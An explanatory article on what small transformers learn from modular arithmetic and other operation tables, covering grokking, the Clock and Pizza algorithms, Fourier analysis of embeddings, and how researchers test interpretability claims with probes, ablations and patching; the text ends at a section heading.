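# What small transformers learn from modular arithmetic and other operation tables

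## What is the model shown, and what must it predict?

An operation table lists the result of combining every pair of elements from a finite set, as a school multiplication table does for the numbers one to ten. Since 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks on part of such a table and tested them on the remaining entries. The networks often predict all of these entries correctly. They are also small enough to analyze closely. For the most studied operation, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, researchers can explain in detail how a trained network computes its answers. Few other neural networks can be explained this fully, so these are useful for testing claims about what a network has learned.

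### Clocks, tables and groups

Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face does this with the modulus 12. Eight hours after seven o'clock it is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and 15 leaves the remainder 3. The possible remainders are the residues, and a modulus p has p of them, from 0 to p − 1. With the modulus 5 the whole addition table fits in a few lines:

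| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The residues under addition form a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set and meets three conditions. The operation is associative, so the placement of brackets makes no difference: (3 + 4) + 2 and 3 + (4 + 2) both give 4 in the table above. An identity element, here 0, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Every element also has an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity. For example, 3 is the inverse of 2 because 2 + 3 gives 0. Modular addition is also commutative, meaning that a + b equals b + a, but some groups are not. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S5, whose operation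 is to carry out one rearrangement after another, and the order usually matters.

None of this depends on what the elements are called. Here is the modulo 5 table again, with a letter in place of each residue, the rows and columns in alphabetical order, and six entries missing:

| ∘ | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | e | c | ? | a | b |
| **b** | c | ? | e | b | d |
| **c** | d | e | b | c | ? |
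| **d** | a | b | c | ? | e |
| **e** | ? | ? | a | e | c |

A patient reader can complete the table without learning that it has to do with addition. Each letter occurs once in every row and once in every column, so a ∘ c must be d, and the other gaps can be filled the same way. The networks are given a larger puzzle of this kind. In the standard experiment, the table has 113 rows and 113 columns, and about 70% of the entries are missing. Elimination alone can't fill an empty cell in this table, because the cell shares its row and column with only about 67 filled ones, which typically leaves 46 or more of the 113 possible answers open.

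### The first experiments

The field goes back to *Grokking* (2022) by Power, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on equations of the form x ∘ y = z. Each equation was a string of five tokens, one each for x, the operation, y, the equals sign and the answer. A token is a single symbol of the model's vocabulary, identified only by its position in the vocabulary list. The network received no decimal digits for numbers and no written-out form for rearrangements, so it could learn about an element only from the equations that contain it. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle.

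For each training run, Power and colleagues used a random fraction of all the equations as the training set and held back the rest. They needed the held-back equations because a network of this size can memorize its training answers. Even when they replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, the network reached 100% accuracy on the training set, wrong answers included. A network with a perfect training score may therefore have only stored each answer separately, and testing it on the held-back equations is the only way to tell whether it has learned anything more general.

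Power and colleagues tried about a dozen operations. Modulo 97 these included addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials, such as x² + xy + y²; in S5 they included plain composition. The network learned to complete a variety of these tables, and it tended to need less data for operations where the order of x and y makes no difference. It also learned an operation with no simple algebraic description, which divides x by y if y is odd and subtracts y from x if y is even. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training equations and did not learn to complete the rest of the table within the training time allowed, even when it was given 95% of the table.

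The tokens carry no information beyond which token they are, so two tables that differ only in the names of their elements pose the same problem. Multiplication of the non-zero residues modulo 97 and addition modulo 96 are two such tables. This is because, modulo a prime number, every residue except 0 is a power of some fixed residue, and multiplying powers means adding exponents. Modulo 5, that fixed residue can be 2, whose powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Replacing each of these numbers with its exponent turns the multiplication table for 1 to 4 into the addition table modulo 4, so that 2 × 3 = 1 becomes 1 + 3 = 0. Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division modulo 97, whose tables are related in nearly this way, took about the same amount of data to learn.

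### From token to answer

Most later work on the internals of these models uses a simpler set-up from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The operation is always addition modulo 113, so the input omits the operation token and has just three tokens, "a b =". Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. Their network has one layer, while OpenAI's had two. This design remains close to the standard. For example, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, used a one-layer transformer of the same dimensions for the moduli 59, 97 and 113.

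Take the input "50 80 =". The right answer is 17, since 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17.

The vocabulary has 114 tokens: the residues from 0 to 112 and the equals sign. Each token enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 114 numbers with a 1 in the slot assigned to that token and 0 everywhere else.

The first operation multiplies this vector by the embedding matrix E, which has 128 rows and one column for each token. Multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector picks out a single column, so the effect is to fetch 128 numbers stored for the token 50. Those numbers are the token's embedding. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The network then adds another learned vector, q, that depends only on whether the token comes first, second or third. Without it "50 80" and "80 50" would look alike, which does no harm in addition but would be fatal in subtraction. Writing t₁, t₂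 and t₃ for the three one-hot vectors, the result at each position is

xᵢ = E tᵢ + qᵢ.

So far the three positions have had nothing to do with one another. Attention is the step that brings them together, and the only one in which information moves between positions. The layer has four attention heads. Each head compares the vector at "=" with the vectors at all three positions and turns the comparisons into three positive weights α, β and γ that sum to 1. It uses the weights to form a mixture of the vectors, passes the mixture through two learned matrices, V and O, and adds the outcome to what already stands at "=":

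h = x₃ + the sum over the four heads of O V (α x₁ + β x₂ + γ x₃).

Each head has its own matrices and weights. In the trained model of Nanda and colleagues, the weight on the equals sign, γ, averages between 0.1% and 0.4%, so each head's output is almost entirely a blend of the vectors for a and b.

Next comes the feed-forward layer, usually called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). It has 512 units, or neurons. Each computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in h and outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 if it is not, a rule known as ReLU. A further matrix converts the 512 outputs back into 128 numbers, and the network adds these to h. Leaving out constant terms, and writing M and N for the two matrices,

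r = h + N ReLU(M h).

ReLU matters here because, apart from the attention weights, everything else in the network only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices.

The last matrix, U, turns r into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The model's prediction is the answer with the highest logit. If training has gone well, the highest logit for "50 80 =" is the one for 17.

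A formula converts the logits into probabilities, and training slightly adjusts every weight in all these matrices to make the right answers to the training pairs more probable. In this set-up, it does so once per epoch, which is one pass through the whole training set. A penalty called weight decay also pushes all the weights towards zero. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports roughly 220,000 adjustable weights for a one-layer network of this shape with modulus 97. That is more than fifty for every training pair in the modulus 113 experiment.

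The model receives each token's position in a list, never a quantity. The one-hot vector for 80 is no larger than the vector for 50, and the vectors for 80 and 81 are exactly as far apart as those for 80 and 3. Informal descriptions of the experiment tend to omit this. The blog post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’* objects that it is misleading to say the network literally takes a and b as its inputs, since a one-hot vector has already replaced the size of the number with the position of a 1. The model has to learn any order or spacing among the residues from the training equations, and it does so by placing the residues around circles and adding them as angles.

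### Late generalisation

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all of its training equations right. Its accuracy on the held-back equations barely improved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They named this delayed improvement grokking, after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something completely. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team discovered it by accident when the person running the training went on vacation and forgot to stop it. Power and colleagues deliberately made the published run extreme, choosing settings that show how late the improvement can begin.

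Grokking is when a network starts to answer unseen pairs correctly long after it has fitted the training pairs. Plots of training and test accuracy against epochs show this. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a rerun of the modulus 113 experiment, training accuracy passes 99% at epoch 136. Test accuracy stays near chance, which is under 1% with 113 possible answers, for thousands of epochs. It then climbs steeply, passing 90% at epoch 10,017. Both finish at 100%. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) divides such a run into a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase.

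The delay before generalisation depends heavily on the settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20% of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97, because models trained on larger fractions generalise without the delay. For composition in S5, Power and colleagues found that when the training set was about 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of training data increased the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) also stress that grokking vanishes if the model size, weight decay or amount of data is not right. Its cause is still disputed. Bertolotti and Cazzola review eleven proposed mechanisms and conclude that none fully explains it.

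Grokking thus describes when a network learns, and a network can learn the complete, correct table without it. Larger claims have been made about what the network has learned by the end of training. Quanta Magazine wrote that the network OpenAI left running "seemed to develop an understanding of the problem". But that network was trained on strings of tokens with no numerical values attached, and it was given no explanation of what a modulus was.

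Such a network gives correct answers for table entries that were not in its training data. People disagree about what this shows the network has learned.

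## How does a trained model compute a modular sum?

Nanda and colleagues found that their one-layer transformer adds residues much as a clock adds hours. It stores each residue as a direction, adds the two directions, and compares the result with the direction of every possible answer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the Clock and explained it with a meeting that starts at ten and lasts three hours. Each hour takes up 30 degrees of the clock face, so the hand starts at 300 degrees and turns another 90, ending at 390. Because a full turn brings the hand back to where it was, 390 degrees is the same direction as 30 degrees, or one o'clock, without a separate step to subtract twelve.

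### Adding directions

A network has no hand to turn, so it works with coordinates. Take a whole number k, the frequency, and write w for 2πk/p. Angles here are in radians, so 2π is a full turn. The residue a then has the point

(cos wa, sin wa)

on a circle of radius 1. When k is 1, the residues go round the circle in counting order. At a higher frequency each step from one residue to the next covers k times the angle, so the residues land in a different order.

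Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

If a + b is p or more, its point has completed a full turn and is at the same position as the point for the remainder, so the network doesn't need a separate step for the modulus. The hard part is multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, because most of the network's operations can only add.

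A third identity scores each candidate answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc.

This step is easy for a network because cos wc and sin wc are fixed for each c, so a matrix can hold them. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. The network adds up these scores at several frequencies to get the logit for c.

Here is 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each residue takes up a seventh of a turn, about 51.4 degrees. The point for 5 is (−0.223, −0.975) and the point for 4 is (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The result, (−0.223, 0.975), is the point for 2, which is the right answer because 9 leaves the remainder 2. The third identity then produces these scores:

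| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |

### Finding the circles in the weights

Nothing inside a trained network is labelled as an angle. To find the circles, Nanda and colleagues used the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. One row of the embedding matrix E, leaving out the equals sign, is a list of 113 numbers f(0), f(1), ..., f(112), one for each residue. Any such list equals

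f(x) = A₀ + the sum over k = 1, ..., 56 of Aₖ cos(2πkx/113) + Bₖ sin(2πkx/113).

The constant A₀ is the average of the list. Aₖ is 2/113 times the sum of f(x) cos(2πkx/113) over all 113 values of x, and Bₖ is the same with sine in place of cosine. The frequencies stop at 56 because the waves for k and 113 − k are the same apart from a sign. This gives 113 coefficients for 113 numbers, so the transform changes the coordinates without losing information.

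These coordinates are useful because a list with no periodic pattern spreads over all 56 frequencies, as the random embedding does at the start of training. In the trained model's embedding, only six frequencies had more than a negligible size, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. Which frequencies become key depends on the random starting weights. Four more runs of the same experiment ended with three or four key frequencies each, and in one run they were 40, 44 and 53.

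### Why one circle is not enough

Modulo 7, the correct answer scores 0.377 higher than its closest rivals. Modulo 113, neighbouring points on the circle are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the closest rivals score 0.9985 against the correct answer's 1, a margin of about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't widen this margin. Because 113 is prime, every frequency places the residues on the same 113 points in a different order, so some wrong answer is always one step from the correct one.

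But it isn't the same rival each time. At frequency 14 the closest rivals are the candidates 8 above and 8 below the right answer, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of a full round. At frequency 35 those two candidates are almost on the opposite side of the circle. The table shows how far the right answer outscores a rival 8 away at each key frequency, if all five count equally:

| Frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | All five |
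|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.0015 | 1.990 | 0.181 | 0.014 | 1.418 | 3.6 |

With these five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the candidates 16 away from the right answer, and their logits are about 2.4 lower. The size of this margin matters because the formula that turns logits into probabilities depends on the differences between them. With one circle, the margin is 0.0015, so the closest wrong answer is almost as probable as the right one. To make the right answer a thousand times as probable, a network with one circle would have to multiply its logits by about 4,500. With five circles, it has to multiply them by about 3, which incurs a much smaller weight decay penalty.

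Using every frequency would separate the right answer perfectly from the wrong ones. Modulo 7 there are three frequencies, and a wrong candidate scores 0.623 at one, −0.223 at another and −0.901 at the third. The total is −0.5 for every wrong candidate and 3 for the right one. Modulo 113 the totals would be −0.5 and 56. Some networks come close to this. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a wide network without attention on addition modulo 23 and found that it used all 11 possible frequencies.

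### Why waves suit this task

Spencer Becker-Kahn argues in *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’*, written after the algorithm had come out, that sines and cosines are close to the obvious choice for a network whose inputs are one-hot vectors and not numbers. On one-hot vectors, modular addition is convolution, an operation that mathematicians know well.

Convolution combines two lists f and g into a third:

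(f ∗ g)(t) = the sum over all s of f(s) g(t − s),

where t − s wraps around modulo p. Without the wrapping, the same formula gives the odds for the total of two dice: to find the chance of a total t, go through every result s of the first die and multiply its chance by the chance that the second die shows t − s. A one-hot vector is like a die that always lands on the same face. If the first always shows 5 and the second always shows 4, only one term of the sum survives, and modulo 7 it is the one for t = 2. The convolution of the one-hot vectors for a and b is the one-hot vector for their modular sum.

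A convolution modulo 113 involves 113 × 113 products in the original coordinates. The Fourier transform reduces it to one multiplication per frequency. At frequency w, the one-hot vector for the residue a becomes a point on a circle at angle wa. Multiplying two such points as complex numbers adds their angles, and the real and imaginary parts of the product give the identities for cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b). Becker-Kahn points out that the Fourier basis is essentially the only one that simplifies all convolutions at once in this way.

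A lookup table would have to store 12,769 separate answers, while five circles take ten numbers for each residue, or 1,130 in all, and every entry in the table is computed from them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as representing the whole addition table with shared features rather than independent entries, but adds that a network need not follow the formula literally.

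The argument shows that a solution made of waves is available and takes little computation, but not that a network must learn it. Ordinary addition, without wrapping, is also a convolution of one-hot vectors, yet a network could do it by placing the numbers along a line in order of size and adding their positions. Modulo 113, a line needs an extra step to subtract 113 from large totals, while a circle does not, so wrapping accounts for some of what the argument attributes to convolution. Training also need not find the most convenient coordinates. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on this task does not in general leave it with a single frequency.

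### What each layer does

The embedding performs the first step, since it can store any numbers for a token, including the cosines and sines of an angle.

Attention can do some of the multiplying, because the weights in each head's mixture themselves depend on a and b. The equals sign gets almost no weight, so if the weight on a is α, the weight on b is 1 − α. Nanda and colleagues found that α follows a simple wave pattern. With a suitable starting point for the wave, it is

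α ≈ ½ + m (cos wa − cos wb)

for some constant m. This formula accounts for 98 to 99% of the variance of α in each head, meaning the share of its variation over all pairs that the formula reproduces. Now suppose that the head is mixing sin wa with sin wb. The result is

α sin wa + (1 − α) sin wb ≈ ½ (sin wa + sin wb) + m (cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb).

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives −m (sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb) plus terms that depend on a alone or on b alone. The first part equals −m sin w(a + b), and later matrices can correct its sign and scale.

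Only two of the four heads in the trained model work like this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two heads both follow frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so their products cancel. The MLP therefore has to compute the products for 14, 41 and 42. Together, the two heads at frequency 42 amplify the existing waves at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this makes up for weight decay, which keeps the embedding small.

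Most of the MLP's 512 neurons each specialise in one frequency. For 433 of them, a formula built from the sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, and from products of two of these, explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. The neurons form groups by frequency, and the group for frequency 14 has 44 neurons.

Two matrices, N and U, lead from the neurons to the logits, and their product acts as one matrix. (The input to the MLP also reaches U directly, but cutting that route left the model's accuracy unchanged, so Nanda and colleagues ignored it.) Almost everything in the combined matrix comes down to ten patterns over the candidates c, namely cos wc and sin wc at each of the five key frequencies. What remains is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Each pattern comes with a weighted sum of neuron outputs, and the third identity predicts what that sum should be.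 For cos wc at frequency 14 it should be proportional to cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The trained model computes roughly

44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb,

which is very nearly the right combination. Across the ten patterns, the prediction explains 93 to 98% of the variance.

### How much of the model this explains

The algorithm computes the logit for each possible answer c as a weighted sum of cos w(a + b − c) over the five key frequencies w. The model produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 input pairs, or about 1.4 million in total. Nanda and colleagues fitted only the five weights, and the formula explained 95% of the variance in these logits.

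To test whether the model needs the missing 5%, they replaced the model's logits with the formula's values and measured the loss on the test pairs. The loss, which training reduces, is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so lower is better. It fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore does the task better than the network it describes, which suggests that most of what the formula leaves out is noise. Ablations support this, since removing the key frequencies ruins the model's predictions and removing everything else improves them.

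The fit is looser for some other models. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with the moduli 53 and 109, with two layers, and with training sets of 40 to 90% of the table. They conclude that every model that had weight decay and generalised uses some version of the algorithm, and for most of these models the formula explains between 84 and 99% of the variance in the logits. The exception is a model trained on 80% of the table, with only two key frequencies, 38 and 41. Although this model gets more than 99.95% of the test pairs right, the formula explains just 64% of the variance in its logits, and Nanda and colleagues do not say what accounts for the rest.

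The formula is also a worse fit for models trained with dropout, an alternative to weight decay that switches off neurons at random during training. With a fifth of the neurons off at a time, the formula explained only 71 to 74% of the variance, even with eight or nine key frequencies, and the embeddings were no longer concentrated on a few waves. Nanda and colleagues attributed this to insufficient training and to the redundancy that dropout requires, but did not test either explanation.

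### How the MLP multiplies

The largest gap in the original account concerns the MLP. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that Nanda and colleagues described the layer's inputs and outputs but not how it computes one from the other. It isn't obvious how ReLU, which only sets negative totals to zero, could multiply two waves.

Part of the answer is that ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term can only add inputs. The |x|/2 term is the same for x and −x, as x² is, and squaring a sum produces products, because (u + v)² contains 2uv. To test whether the network relies on the |x|/2 term, He et al. replaced the ReLU in their trained network for addition modulo 23 with other functions, without retraining. With |x|, x² or x⁴, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, which change sign when x does, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate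 expected from guessing among 23 answers.

A single neuron still gives a poor result because it mixes the wanted term with others. In He and colleagues' network, each neuron's weights trace a wave at one frequency, with its own starting point, or phase. Only the unwanted terms depend on the phase, so most of them cancel when the phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

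Yip and colleagues worked out the same step for one-layer transformers whose attention always gives a and b equal weight. Such a network can only average the two points before the MLP. The average points in the direction halfway between them, at the angle w(a + b)/2, or exactly opposite, so the MLP has to double the angle. (Zhong and colleagues call this variant the Pizza.) Apart from a scaling factor that depends on a − b, the sum over the neurons approximates an integral over all phases φ from −π to π:

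∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

The right-hand side is the score that the Clock needs. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. In the main model that Yip and colleagues studied, with modulus 59, the neurons' sum was within 3 to 5% of the integral. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for a network without attention. If the network's weights are cosine waves with random phases, the probability that it gives the right modular sum approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

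An MLP can thus do all the multiplying by itself, so it is less clear what attention contributes in an ordinary transformer. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that it contributes very little. They examined networks for addition modulo 59, including a model that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In that model, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency looked like the plain sum of the two points on the circle, with more than 99% of their variance in two dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that multiplying before the MLP is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Nanda and colleagues did find products in the output of two heads, though in a different model with a different modulus. In both accounts, the network places the residues on circles at a few frequencies and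 scores the answers by cosines, but the accounts differ on where the multiplication between those two steps takes place.

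## How do researchers find and check what is inside?

Both accounts of where the multiplication takes place are based on what researchers could read in a network's internal activity, which can differ from what the network uses. In Nanda and colleagues' model, for example, the embedding's sixth frequency is easy to read, but later layers make no significant use of it. Researchers therefore have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses.

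### Looking for circles

Researchers often start by plotting the embeddings. Each residue has 128 numbers, too many to plot directly, so they use principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If the network has placed the residues on one large circle, a plot of the first two components shows a ring. This method requires no guess about the algorithm and works however the residues are labeled. But it picks directions only by how much the embeddings vary, so when a network has several circles of similar size, each component can mix them, and the plot looks tangled even though every circle is intact.

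A Fourier spectrum separates the circles by frequency. Researchers can also use it to compare networks by the share of the embedding's energy (its squared size) in the few strongest frequencies. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the top five frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in a transformer but about 75% in two networks without attention. The study suggests that attention favours sparse solutions.

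However, a spectrum only shows patterns that repeat when the residues are listed in a particular order. The usual order, 0, 1, 2 and so on, is the wrong one for modular multiplication.

### Modular multiplication and the choice of basis

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. For addition, a few frequencies stood out in the embedding. For multiplication, all frequencies were about equally strong, and the cosine components were larger than the sine components. The researchers concluded that multiplication needs every frequency.

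Furuta and colleagues also froze parts of a model trained on one operation and trained the remaining parts on a different one. With addition and multiplication, a frozen embedding from either operation made the other harder to learn. But when they froze everything between the embedding and the output matrix instead, the layers from either operation sped up learning of the other, at least with small training sets. They suggested that the two tasks need different representations but might share an algorithm.

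Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that they do share one. The exponents that turn multiplication into addition are discrete logarithms, and the residue whose powers they belong to is the generator. Modulo 7 the generator can be 3:

| Residue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 amounts to adding their base-3 logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ = 27 and 4 × 5 = 20 both leave the remainder 6 when divided by 7. A network that can add angles can therefore multiply nonzero residues if it places each one at the angle given by its logarithm.

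Now suppose that a network has done this, with one step of the logarithm taking up a sixth of a turn. The first coordinate of each residue is the cosine of its angle. In counting order, from 1 to 6, these cosines are

1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1,

which doesn't look like a wave of any one frequency. In order of the logarithm, the residues run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and the same numbers become

1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5,

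a single wave. The ordinary Fourier transform uses counting order. If 0 sits at the centre of the circle, the transform divides the energy of the two coordinates exactly equally among the three possible frequencies. The same happens for every prime modulus, by a result on sums of roots of unity that goes back to Gauss. One circle in logarithm order thus has a perfectly flat spectrum in counting order, and a flat spectrum is what Furuta and colleagues reported. The excess of cosines could have a similar origin. A wave with an even frequency in logarithm order has the same value at a and at p − a, and such a wave contains only cosines in counting order.

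Nguyen trained the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues on 30% of the multiplication table modulo 113, leaving out 0, and computed the spectrum in both orders:

| | Counting order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the spectrum (0 = flat, 1 = one frequency) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

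The principal components of the embedding looked like noise when the numbers were in counting order, but several became waves when the numbers were reordered by logarithm. Results were similar for ten prime moduli from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies. About 80% of the models trained for modulus 113 from different random starting weights showed the same mechanism, and the rest remain unexplained.

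Nguyen is only partly right that earlier work missed this by using the ordinary transform. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, had already written down weights for multiplication that are waves in the logarithm. They also found these waves in a trained network without attention, modulo 97, after reordering its weights. Before that, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, had given exact weights for any operation that applies one function to a, another to b, and a third to the sum of the results. Multiplication has this form, with logarithms as the first two functions. The 2026 paper extended the finding to transformers and explained the flat spectrum. It still doesn't fit with *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025), which reports clear peaks for multiplication in the ordinary spectrum that circles in logarithm order could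 not produce on their own.

The multiplication table fixes the logarithms used to reorder the residues, apart from the choice of generator. This prevents researchers from creating a wave simply by sorting the values, which would make any list of numbers look smooth. There are 48 generators modulo 113, and switching from one to another only renumbers the frequencies. The main limitation is that researchers must know the structure of the task before choosing the order. If nobody has analysed a network's task, a flat spectrum is no evidence that the network lacks structure.

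Nguyen shows that waves in the logarithm can be read from the embedding and the neurons. It is reasonable to infer, by analogy with addition, that the network uses these waves to multiply, but Nguyen reports no ablations and doesn't test this inference.

### Fitting formulas and training probes

After proposing a formula based on a spectrum, a researcher can fit it to a neuron's output over all input pairs and measure how much of the variance it explains. The formula Nanda and colleagues fitted to single neurons has at most 15 coefficients for 12,769 outputs, so a close fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

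A formula can fit well and still describe the wrong mechanism. Yip and colleagues found an example in their transformers that use the Pizza. At each frequency, the Pizza should give a candidate c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c),

while the Clock's score lacks the first factor. Yet in their main model the Clock's formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the Pizza's only 86%. The reason turned out to be a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency, which compensates for the pairs where the first factor is close to zero. When Yip and colleagues isolated the contribution of the |x|/2 part of ReLU, the order reversed, with 99% for the Pizza and 85% for the Clock. Anyone who had fitted only the final logits would have named the wrong algorithm.

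A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property of the input from a network's internal activity. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations. Probe results are easy to misread when there are few distinct inputs. If each of 113 residues is represented by 128 numbers, random embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any list of 113 values, some weighted sum reproduces it exactly. A probe could therefore learn to tell from an untrained embedding whether a residue's English name contains the letter "e". For the same reason, there are always two directions along which an untrained embedding forms a perfect circle. Researchers can guard against this by training the probe on some of the residues and testing it on the others, where a probe of a random embedding can do no better than chance.

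A probe that passes this test shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. It would find the unused sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' embedding as readily as the five key ones. The ten weighted sums of neuron outputs that they examined are stronger evidence because they come from the model's own matrix from neurons to logits, so whatever lies along those ten directions contributes to the logits.

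### Removing parts and swapping them

Ablation directly tests whether a model uses part of its internal activity, by removing that part and measuring how the output changes. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the MLP activity that lies along the ten directions, the loss on test pairs halved, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When they removed only that part, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The ten directions are therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task.

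The formula fitted 433 neurons well. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the formula's values raised the loss by 3%. Keeping only the terms that depend on a + b lowered the loss by 77%.

The ablations of whole frequencies are weaker evidence about the mechanism because they acted on the logits, the end of the computation. They confirm that the output consists of the five key waves but don't show how the network produces them.

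The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing part and on how researchers measure the damage. In the same model, ablating the direct route around the MLP left accuracy unchanged but raised the loss. Setting the route to zero raised it almost fourfold, to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, and setting it to its average value raised it threefold. A bigger worry is that an ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. If the network then fails, the cause may be the unusual state rather than the missing information.

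Patching avoids some of this by using activity that the network actually produced. The researcher runs the network on one input, stores part of its activity, and inserts it into a run on another input. For example, the inputs "50 80 =" and "20 80 =" have the answers 17 and 100 modulo 113. If the circles carry the first number, replacing the circle coordinates of 20 in the second run with those of 50 should change the answer from 100 to 17. Researchers score such tests by how often the network's answer after a swap matches the answer that the proposed algorithm gives after the same swap.

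Patching can still mislead researchers about how a network works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute over whether patching can activate a dormant pathway, one that has no effect in normal operation, and so suggest a mechanism that the network doesn't use. Defenders of the method replied that the resulting explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network. This is a good reply if control is the aim, but in making it they concede that the explanation may not describe the mechanism the network normally uses.

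Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested how strongly passing an intervention supports an explanation. Stander and colleagues had proposed that neurons in networks trained on the rearrangements in S5 respond to cosets, which are sets of rearrangements with something in common, such as moving the first object to third place. They had supported this explanation with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. They conclude that an intervention can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it.

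### Turning an explanation into a proof

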